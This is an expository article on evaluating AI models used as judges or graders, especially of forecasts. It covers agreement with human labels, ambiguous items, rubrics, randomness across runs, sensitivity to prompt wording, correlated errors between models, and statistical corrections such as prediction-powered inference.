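Judge B is as accurate as the people. Judge A is better than they are and loses credit whenever it corrects a wrong label. Judge C repeats all of the labeller's mistakes and adds 32 of its own. In general:

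accuracy = match rate − label error rate + 2 × share of items where the label is wrong and the judge is right

The labels alone cannot show how large the last term is.

A second person's labels would help identify a judge that repeats the first person's mistakes. If the second person's errors are independent of the judges' errors, Judge A will match about 73% of the new labels, Judge B 68% and Judge C 49%. Judge C can't match the separate mistakes of several people at once, which is a good reason to collect several grades per item, as GDPval and HealthBench do. More labels would not expose a judge that makes only the mistakes most people make.

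The example also shows that a judge can agree with a person more often than another person does. A perfect judge would match 80 of the first person's labels, 12 more than another person would. The accuracy of the labels limits a judge's score. If people err independently and are right more than half the time, their labels are right more often than they agree with each other.

Lehner and colleagues' formula gives a rough estimate of how accurate GDPval's experts and AI judge were. If every comparison had a right answer, errors were independent and ties were rare, experts who agreed with each other 70.8% of the time would each be right 82% of the time. A judge that agreed with them 65.7% of the time would be right 74% of the time, so a 5-point gap in agreement would mean an 8-point gap in accuracy. A perfect judge would agree with the experts 82% of the time.

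A judge can agree with physicians more often than they agree with each other just by predicting the majority verdict, so Gemma's result on HealthBench does not prove that it knows more medicine than the physicians. Suppose 70% of physicians would say that a response meets some criterion and 30% would say it does not. Two physicians will agree 58% of the time, while a judge that always gives the majority verdict will match a physician 70% of the time, even if the majority is wrong. Gemma could have outscored the physicians this way, by being more accurate, or both.

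Fable 5 matched 60% of the labels on TASTE overall, but its mistakes were not spread evenly. It matched 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, so it must have matched only about 4 of the other 18, which is much worse than guessing. On pairs of that kind, with the same filters, researchers agreed 83% of the time.

Baig and colleagues found a likely cause. Their scoring rubric told researchers not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question. The models were given the same rubric but often judged by this anyway. It determined 42% of their decisions when both proposals answered the same question, compared with 5% when they did not. Hiding the question raised the models' scores on the 18 pairs by 17 points. So on some pairs Fable 5 consistently rewarded something the researchers were trying to ignore, which is different from simply being less reliable than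 they were.

Agreement with people's preferences can't by itself show that a judge is better than those people, but the outcome of the work sometimes can. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) scored models by the results of the experiments they designed. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached the same scores as the best human experts with 2.3 times less compute (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). This doesn't contradict TASTE, since designing experiments is a different task from judging proposals and Opus 5.5 was not among TASTE's 19 models.

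### Items with more than one acceptable grade

Transcripts of the discussions in TASTE show why the researchers disagreed. Some disagreements came from mistakes. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know about earlier work. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations, which an experiment might settle. But 21% came from giving different weights to importance, novelty and the chance of success, which two researchers could do even if they both knew everything about a proposal.

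*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* attributes such items to two causes, ambiguity and vagueness. An instruction is ambiguous if it lacks the context a grader needs to work out what its author meant, and vague if it relies on a poorly defined concept. An organiser can often fix ambiguity by adding a sentence, for example to say whether a proposal must answer its question, but "better proposal" would still be vague.

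The usual test handles ambiguous items badly because it makes graders pick one answer. Suppose a website wants an AI judge to find toxic comments. Of 100 comments, 40 are clearly toxic, 30 are clearly harmless and 30 could reasonably get either grade. The human graders mark those last 30 "not toxic". One AI judge grades all the clear comments correctly but marks the ambiguous ones "toxic". Another marks the ambiguous ones "not toxic", as the people do, but gets 14 of the 70 clear comments wrong, missing 8 toxic ones and flagging 6 harmless ones.

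| | Judge that writes "toxic" when in doubt | Judge that makes 14 mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the single human grade | 70 | 86 |
| Gives an acceptable grade | 100 | 86 |
| Errors if the site hides anything arguably toxic | 0 | 44 |
| Errors if the site hides only what is clearly toxic | 30 | 14 |

The usual test ranks the judge that makes mistakes above the one that never gave an unreasonable grade. The human graders' marks would have revealed this difference if they had included every acceptable answer.

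Which judge is better depends on what the site wants to hide. If it wants to hide everything a reasonable person could call toxic, the judge with 14 mistakes also misses all 30 doubtful comments, for a total of 44 errors. If it wants to hide only clearly toxic comments, the other judge wrongly hides those 30. Guerdan and colleagues treat the choice of cut-off as a policy decision. When graders must pick one answer, the cut-off depends on how they tend to answer in doubtful cases, and the website may never notice this.

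If the judges also mark every acceptable answer, the site can apply either rule to the same grades. Adding an option such as "maybe" would also work, as long as the instructions reserve it for items where both answers are reasonable.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, tested how much this matters with nine commercial models and 11 real grading tasks. They selected judges either by agreement with single answers or by agreement with sets of acceptable answers. In the worst case, judges selected by single answers performed 31% worse than those selected by sets. The problem arises because people and models resolve their doubts differently. If both wrote "not toxic" equally often in the same doubtful cases, forcing a choice would distort the ranking of judges less.

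If a judge can mark both answers, it can do so on every comment and always include an acceptable one, so the scoring has to penalise marking too many. People can also mark both answers to avoid thinking. In the toxicity example, the test works only if the graders mark both answers on the 30 doubtful comments and few others.

Graders could mark both "true" and "false" as acceptable verdicts on a vague claim, such as that Iran backed down. An AI judge would then not be penalised for choosing either one. There would still be no single outcome for calculating the forecaster's Brier score, so the organiser would have to annul the prediction or use fractional resolution.

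### One rubric for every item

A single AI judge can grade every item, so a forecaster's score doesn't depend on which grader got which prediction. This is hard for people to match. In GDPval, three experts graded each of three samples per task, or 1,980 comparisons for each model. At an hour or more each, that is about a year of full-time work for one person, so organisers have to divide it among many people, some harsher than others.

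This advantage holds only if the judge is consistent with itself. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier) found that AI judges' scores for the same text varied between runs and were almost arbitrary in the worst case. In TASTE, swapping the order of two proposals changed the probability a model gave one of them by up to 25 percentage points. Baig and colleagues averaged over both orders, which removes the direct effect, but models more sensitive to order still tended to score lower.

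A detailed rubric can reduce the disagreement that comes from different readings. For the prediction about Iran, the criteria might include whether the government accepted a limit it had previously refused, whether the limit was permanent, and what the other side gave up in return. The rubric also needs a rule for combining the answers, because that rule affects how much small errors change the grade. Suppose there are five criteria and a grader has an independent 5% chance of wrongly rejecting each one. If an item must meet all five to be graded "true", the grader will wrongly fail 23% of the items that do. If the grade is instead the share of criteria met, the same errors will lower those items' grades by only 5 points out of 100 on average.

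TASTE tests AI judges with and without a rubric. Fable 5 matched 46% of the labels without the researchers' rubric and 60% with it. Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 40% to 55%, but three other models gained only 1 to 5 points, well within the margin of error of about 10 points. The rubric probably helped some models, but even with it they still judged proposals by the question.

Giving the models examples of the researchers' own preferences had mixed effects. The model Kimi K3 had the highest score in this part of the study, 66%, when given both the rubric and examples, while Claude Opus 5 did worse with examples than without them. The models' explanations often relied on shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular researcher tended to like. These shortcuts can raise a judge's agreement with a group of graders without making it better at judging research.

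A rubric does not guarantee that people will grade consistently. The trained raters in *Better Together* still gave unreliable individual scores, and the physicians in HealthBench reached a kappa of only about 0.34, even though they were answering narrow questions about single criteria. AI judges seem to do better with narrow questions. Gemma-4-31B, a fairly small model, beat the physicians when it judged one criterion at a time, while the best of 19 models fell well short of the researchers when it had to weigh whole proposals. But the two tests differ in many other ways, so this comparison is only weak evidence.

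Two AI judges using the same criteria may also give different totals. *MeditronFO* compares two judges' scores for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Gemma gave the model 6.9 points more on the full HealthBench than OpenAI had reported using GPT-4.1 as the judge, and 11.6 points more on a set of hard questions. On the criteria that physicians had also graded, Gemma gave it 6.4 points less. If each team graded its own run of the model, some of the difference may come from the responses.

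The differences go in both directions, so an organiser could not correct Gemma's scores by subtracting a constant, as they could if it were simply more lenient. *MeditronFO* therefore compares models only when the same judge has graded them all. This makes the comparison more consistent, but it doesn't show whether a different judge would have ranked the models differently.

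## Why agreement among AI judges can mislead, and how to check them

Running an AI judge several times reveals randomness in its grades, rewording its instructions reveals sensitivity to phrasing, and adding models from other companies reveals differences between models. An organiser who trusts verdicts that stay the same across all three tests will still miss a mistake if every model misreads a rule in the same way, in every run and under every wording.

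### Running the same model again

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a judge can give different verdicts on the same item. Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three open models three times each with identical prompts. In one task, the models decided whether a summary was consistent with its source article. Accuracy here is the average of a model's accuracy on consistent summaries and on inconsistent ones.

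| Model | Alpha across three runs | Accuracy of one run | Accuracy of the majority of three | Accuracy with no randomness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.33 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled version) | 0.63 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen 3 | 0.79 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

The models were less consistent when they compared two chatbots' answers, with alphas from 0.27 to 0.56. Qwen 3, the most consistent of the three, gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of those items.

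The main drawback of turning off the randomness is losing the majority vote, which adds 1.2 to 2.5 points of accuracy. Haldar and Hockenmaier warn that turning it off also hurts accuracy directly, but the table shows a loss of only 0.2 to 0.7 points compared with a single run, which is no more than the usual variation between runs.

Newer models with the randomness turned down are much more repeatable. The 16 judges that Norman and colleagues tested for consistency had an average reliability of 0.94 on comparisons from the same collection of chatbot answers, and 0.91 on a harder set. Some variation remains even at this setting. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro compared 50 pairs of answers ten times each and gave the same verdict every time on 40 of them. On the other ten pairs, two runs disagreed about a third of the time, which is roughly the rate you would get if eight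 runs gave one verdict and two gave the other. But the same model won overall in all ten runs. So this randomness matters little for a forecaster's average over many questions, though it could decide a prize that depends on one close question.

Asking an AI judge a close question several times and taking the majority verdict gives a more stable result. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) finds that a majority of 11 runs is enough, on average, to match the majority of 50 runs with 95% probability. But the majority is only the model's usual verdict, which may be wrong. The most repeatable judge that Norman and colleagues tested, Qwen 3 8B, was one of the two that strongly favoured one position. On questions with objectively right answers, its kappa was only 0.29, the third lowest of 21 models.

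### Rewording the question

Some US judges have asked language models what a disputed legal term ordinarily means, for example whether installing a trampoline counts as "landscaping". Purushothama, Min and colleagues tested this practice in *Prompting from the bench* (2025), using 138 insurance disputes that depend on how people understand a word or phrase. In one, a policy covers car "accessories", and an accident damages the driver's GPS system. They gave each dispute to 15 models in nine wordings. In the plainest, they asked whether the driver was covered, "yes or no". In others, they reversed the order of the options or asked whether the model disagreed that the driver was not covered.

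A model gave the same verdict under all nine wordings in only 9 of 2,070 cases, where a case is one model judging one dispute. This is less bad than it sounds, because many of the models were small or had no training in following instructions, some of the wordings would confuse people too, and a single differing answer made a case inconsistent. GPT-4 gave the same verdict all nine times on only 5 of the 138 disputes, but on average 7.4 of its nine answers agreed.

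Awkward wording explains only part of the inconsistency. Four wordings produced 67% of the minority verdicts, but even without those four, only 33% of the cases were unanimous. Purushothama and colleagues also cite a study by Choi that used 2,000 paraphrases of each of five legal scenarios and found considerable sensitivity to wording.

Newer models probably handle negation better, but rewording the prompt still affects them. *JudgeSense* (2026) tested 25 judges on 880 items and compared each judge's agreement across wordings with its agreement across repeated runs. If a judge agrees with itself 94% of the time on repeated runs and 90% after rewording, the rewording accounts for only 4 of the 10 points of disagreement. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, by 0.181 on the task with an ordered scale and by at most 0.057 on the others. If the same holds for grading forecasts, verdicts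 on a five-point scale from "true" to "false" will depend more on the prompt's wording than plain true-or-false verdicts will.

A judge's verdicts can also be stable because it ignores the grading criterion. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the criterion for 1,000 health conversations while leaving the conversations and responses unchanged. A judge that followed the criterion would have reversed its verdict every time, but Gemma changed its verdict in only 16.8% of cases and Llama in 32.2%. A small language model wrote the reversed criteria, so some may not have been true opposites, but this is unlikely to explain such low rates.

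An organiser can run a similar test by changing a forecasting rule. If the organiser first defines "widely used" as "used by more than half of adults" and then as "used by more than a tenth", the verdict on a technology that 30% of adults use should change from "false" to "true". The verdict should not change if the organiser only replaces "more than half" with "a majority".

### Adding other models

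Different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. In a second set, with 349 models and usually ten options, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance.

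Some of this agreement may come from the questions, since a tempting wrong answer could fool people as well, and Kim and colleagues don't compare the models with people. But they find that models from the same company share more errors, and that more accurate models share more errors even when different companies built them. So although more accurate judges make fewer mistakes, a second accurate judge is less likely to catch the ones that remain.

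Two judges that are both wrong on a true-or-false question must give the same answer, so the 60% has no direct equivalent there. The important measure is how often judges are wrong about the same items. Kohli measured this by giving nine models from seven companies the sentence-labelling task that 100 people had done. The task had three options, and the people's most common answer counted as right.

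The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39, which makes a panel of nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. The panel was right on 72.0% of items, and its best member on 71.8%. On two other sets of items, the best member beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points.

All nine models gave the same answer to 319 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, nearly all of those answers would have been right, but 29 (9%) were wrong. On another 22 items, every model was wrong but their answers differed. When all nine were wrong, about half of the mistakes came from seeing a contradiction where most people did not. The models seem to have erred together because they all read "contradicts" more broadly than most people do. Kohli deliberately included many items that had divided the 100 people, so a sizeable minority would probably defend some of these "mistakes".

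Hossain and colleagues found a lower correlation, 0.21, among ten open models that chose the better of two answers, but the ten were still equivalent to only 3.5 independent judges. Changing the model family, prompt style or random seed used in training did not eliminate the shared errors. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes don't help much either. In Kohli's tests, even with access to the right answers, established methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and the accuracy independent judges would have reached.

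### How one reading replaces many

Suppose an organiser has 100 predictions, each saying that a different technology will be "widely used" by 2026. Most people use each of 40 technologies, hardly anyone uses another 40, and between a tenth and half of people use each of the remaining 20. If several people grade every prediction, they will draw the line for "widely used" in different places, so most of their disagreements will be about those 20.

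An AI judge that takes "widely used" to mean "used by most people" will grade all 20 doubtful predictions as false, probably in every run. If the organiser records one verdict per prediction, the results will show 60 "false" verdicts, and readers won't be able to tell the 20 doubtful predictions from the 40 clear failures. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) calls it ambiguity collapse when a model picks one of several legitimate interpretations of a term, bypassing the discussion through which people would normally settle its meaning.

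AI judges may give definite answers to borderline cases because their training rewards confidence and organisations demand a single label. In 2023, an Iowa school district used ChatGPT to find library books that state law had banned for depicting "sex acts". The Bible is a borderline case, but a "yes" or "no" answer doesn't show that.

AI judges may also avoid an undecided verdict even when that option is available. The Gemini agents that resolved 1,499 forecasting questions would not have annulled any of them. In the insurance study, people could answer "can't decide", but the models had to choose between "covered" and "not covered". On one dispute about water damage, GPT-4 strongly favoured "covered", while only 17% of people chose that answer.

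Combining people's grades into one label can hide their disagreement in the same way. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026), which tested AI judges on descriptions of computer code, warns that this often makes the judges seem to match or surpass people on items that people disagree about. It therefore groups items by how much the human graders agreed and compares the judges with people within each group.

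Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that agreement between AI judges can be more troubling than disagreement. They discuss a study in which several models applied broad ethical principles and disagreed in 85% of scenarios about what would benefit humanity. If the models had all agreed, readers might have concluded that each principle had only one correct reading. The warning is fair for terms that reasonable people dispute. But judges also agree when the answer is obvious, so agreement alone doesn't show whether an item was disputable or clear.

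A shared reading can move every forecaster's score in the same direction. In the example, a judge that requires use by most people finds 40% of the predictions true, while one that requires use by a tenth finds 60% true. For a doubtful prediction to which a forecaster gave probability f, the strict reading changes the Brier score by:

f² − (1 − f)² = 2f − 1

This is positive, which is worse for the forecaster, whenever f is above 50%. If a fifth of the predictions are doubtful, the strict reading adds 0.16 to the average score of someone who gave all the doubtful ones 90%, 0.08 for someone who gave them 70% and 0.02 for someone who gave them 55%. Even the smallest of these increases is larger than the 0.015 gap Bosse and colleagues found between the scores of Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5. Forecasters who gave the doubtful predictions less than 50% would get better scores, but futurists mostly publish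 predictions they expect to come true.

Averaging the grades of ten AI judges doesn't remove this shift if they all read the predictions the same way, whereas ten people with different readings would partly cancel out one another's strictness. Grading 10,000 predictions instead of 100 wouldn't help either, because a fifth would still be doubtful and the judge would grade all of those the same way.

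### The case for one published reading

There is still a good argument for using a single AI judge, because it would treat all forecasters alike, even if it read their predictions oddly. If a different person grades each forecaster, one grader might accept all 20 doubtful predictions and another might reject them all. Two equally good forecasters could then end up 20 percentage points apart.

The political economist Andrew Hall takes this further in *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*, published by a16z crypto, a venture capital firm whose research lab he works with. He proposes that betting markets choose a model version, a prompt and a set of sources before trading opens, and record the choice where nobody can change it. Traders who dislike the judge can stay away, and the rest can take into account how it tends to rule. "The model doesn't have to be perfect; it has to be predictable,"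 Hall writes. The model also has no money at stake, unlike UMA's token holders.

This argument works best for new questions, because forecasters can adjust to a reading only if they know it in advance. Someone who would give 90% to "used by a tenth of people" might give 40% to "used by most people". The argument is weaker for old forecasts such as Kurzweil's, since he made them without knowing how a judge would read "common". A strict judge would grade him and a more cautious writer by the same rule, but the rule would lower his score more if more of his predictions were borderline. If 30 of one writer's 100 predictions are borderline and only 5 of another's 100 are, the strict reading lowers the first writer's accuracy by up to 30 percentage points and the second's by at most 5.

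A published prompt can also leave the model's interpretation unclear. If it says "widely used" without a threshold, traders have to test invented cases to find the one the model applies. Publishing "more than half of adults" would be clearer. It would also partly answer Gur-Arieh and colleagues' complaint that nobody can see or challenge a model's choice of meaning, since people could argue about the threshold before the contest starts.

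Committing to one model doesn't completely settle the verdict either. Norman and colleagues warn that companies sometimes change the models they host without announcing it, so the organiser would need a model that can be stored and run independently. Even a fixed version can give different verdicts on the same close case, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did on ten items, and close cases are the most likely to be disputed. A market could reduce this problem by committing in advance to the majority verdict from, say, 11 runs.

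Finally, a fixed rule can depend on something other than the event that traders care about. Hall describes a contract on when a US government shutdown would end, which relied on a government agency's website. The president signed the funding bill on November 12, but the website didn't report the end of the shutdown until the next day, so traders who had correctly picked November 12 lost. An AI judge that followed the rule would have been consistent and neutral, but those traders would still have lost.

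### Having people grade a random sample

The most direct way to check an AI judge is to have several people separately grade some of the same predictions without seeing its verdicts.

The sample should be random, because a sample of only the predictions on which AI judges disagree would miss their shared errors, as Kota's test on betting contracts showed. It also has to be fairly large. If people find 10 errors among 100 verdicts, the 95% interval for the judge's error rate runs from about 6% to 17%. If only 5% of predictions came true, a random sample of 100 will include about five of them, too few to measure how often the judge fails to recognise one. An organiser can add more predictions that the judge marked true, as long as the calculation gives them less weight.

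Rewording the instructions can reveal doubtful cases with less work. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a process for moderating online content in which a model judges each case under several paraphrases of the same policy. If the verdicts differ, the system treats the case as borderline and sends it to the people who write the policy. The same method could work for forecasts, but it finds only cases near the model's cutoff. If the model's cutoff for "widely used" is firmly at half the population, every paraphrase will lead it to reject a technology that 15% of people use, even if human graders are evenly split.

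### Correcting the total

A graded sample makes it possible to correct the judge's total. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains how to do this with two figures. Sensitivity is the share of truly correct items that the judge marks correct, and specificity is the share of truly incorrect items that it marks incorrect. For forecasts, "correct" means that the prediction came true. The judge's "true" verdicts include the successes it recognises and the failures it wrongly accepts:

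observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, and marks 60% of predictions true. The corrected share is (0.6 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.8 − 1), or about 57%. Lehner and colleagues' correction for their human graders is the special case where sensitivity and specificity are equal.

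The correction is small here, even though the judge makes many mistakes, because most of them cancel out in the total. The judge wrongly rejects about 6% of all the predictions and wrongly accepts about 9%. The formula corrects only the total and can't identify which individual verdicts are wrong.

The corrected figure is also uncertain, because the two rates are estimates. If the organiser estimates them from 50 true and 50 false predictions, the 95% interval for the corrected share runs from about 48% to 67%, which includes the original 60%. With 500 of each, it runs from about 54% to 60%. The uncertainty grows as the denominator shrinks. If sensitivity and specificity are both 0.6, the denominator is 0.2, and the correction multiplies any error in the observed share by five.

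*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against assuming that one set of error rates applies to every system compared. Suppose an AI judge grades two forecasters and marks 60% of each one's predictions true, with a sensitivity of 0.9 for both. If its specificity is 0.8 for the first forecaster and 0.9 for the second, the corrected shares are 57% and 62.5%. An organiser who pools the two samples will estimate a specificity of about 0.85 and a corrected share of 60% for both forecasters.

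A judge's error rates are especially likely to differ between forecasters when the forecasters are AI models. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for others and found that this overrated models less accurate than that model and underrated more accurate ones. When the key was wrong, answers that repeated its mistake counted as right, and correct answers counted as wrong. The overrating was sometimes particularly large for models from the same company. Looking up the outcome should reduce these problems, but only checking a sample of grades for each forecaster can show by how much.

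### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference combines a small set of human grades with a large set of AI grades to estimate a total. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) traces the method to Angelopoulos and colleagues. In its simplest form, the estimate is the judge's average over the predictions that only it graded, plus the average difference between the human and AI grades on the sample that both graded:

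estimate = AI average on the large set + average of (human grade − AI grade) on the sample

Suppose the judge marks 60% of 2,000 predictions true. People and the judge both grade another 200, and the people mark 3 percentage points fewer of them true. Subtracting that difference from 60% gives an estimate of 57%. With the error rates from the earlier example, its 95% margin of error is about 5.6 points, compared with 6.9 points for the 200 human grades alone. A later version, PPI++, adjusts the weight given to the AI grades. The best weight here is about 0.65, which reduces the margin to 5.1 points, the same as about 370 human grades alone would give.

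Kohli cites a proof that no correction method can reduce the number of human grades needed by more than half if the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates. This limit may not apply to a judge that looks up what happened, because it has an advantage over the forecaster. Most versions of the method require the organiser to decide how to choose the sample before seeing any grades. An organiser who keeps adding questions because the first results look odd needs one of the newer versions designed for this.

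### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test that organisers can use to decide whether an AI judge can replace human graders. The test leaves out one human grader at a time and compares how well that person's grades and the AI judge's grades match those of the remaining people. The judge gets a small allowance because it is cheaper, and it passes if it does well enough against at least half of the human graders. Across ten datasets, Calderon and colleagues found that the six models they tested could sometimes replace people.

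The original test needs the same people to grade all the items, which volunteers often won't do. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws several human grades for each item, replaces one with the AI judge's grade, and checks whether agreement within the group falls by more than an acceptable amount. About 100 items are often enough. Models passed in about half of the real cases, and whether they passed depended mainly on the task.

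### When people dispute the sample too

All these methods treat the human grades as the standard, so a dispute between people can change the result even when the AI verdicts and the facts stay the same. In the example of the 100 technologies, the strict AI judge marks 40% of predictions true. If the people who grade the sample are equally strict, they find no errors, and the corrected total stays at 40%. If they instead count any technology that a tenth of people use as a success, the judge has marked only 40 of the 60 successes true, so its sensitivity is 0.67. Its specificity is 1, so the corrected total is 0.4 / 0.67, or 60%.

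Prediction-powered inference would also give about 40% or 60%, depending on who graded the sample. A larger sample would only narrow the margin of error around that figure. If the organiser averages grades from equal numbers of strict and lenient graders, the estimate will be about 50%, which neither group would accept.

The alternative annotator test has a different weakness, which is that an AI judge can pass it by being a good substitute for one person on a panel, even if it would be a poor substitute for the whole panel. When graders are split evenly between the two readings, any two people agree on all 80 clear predictions and, on average, on half of the 20 doubtful ones, or 90% in total. The strict AI judge also agrees with a randomly chosen person 90% of the time, so it should pass. But a large panel of people would accept half of the doubtful predictions on average, while a panel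 of identical strict judges would accept none.

An organiser can show the dispute by letting graders mark every verdict they consider reasonable, as Guerdan and colleagues recommend, and then calculating the total twice. The total is 40% if the doubtful predictions count as false and 60% if they count as true. The organiser can report this range alongside the usual margin of error, which covers only chance differences in which predictions were sampled. Graders with a firm private definition may still mark only one verdict, so the organiser should also publish the individual grades to show where people were confident but disagreed.
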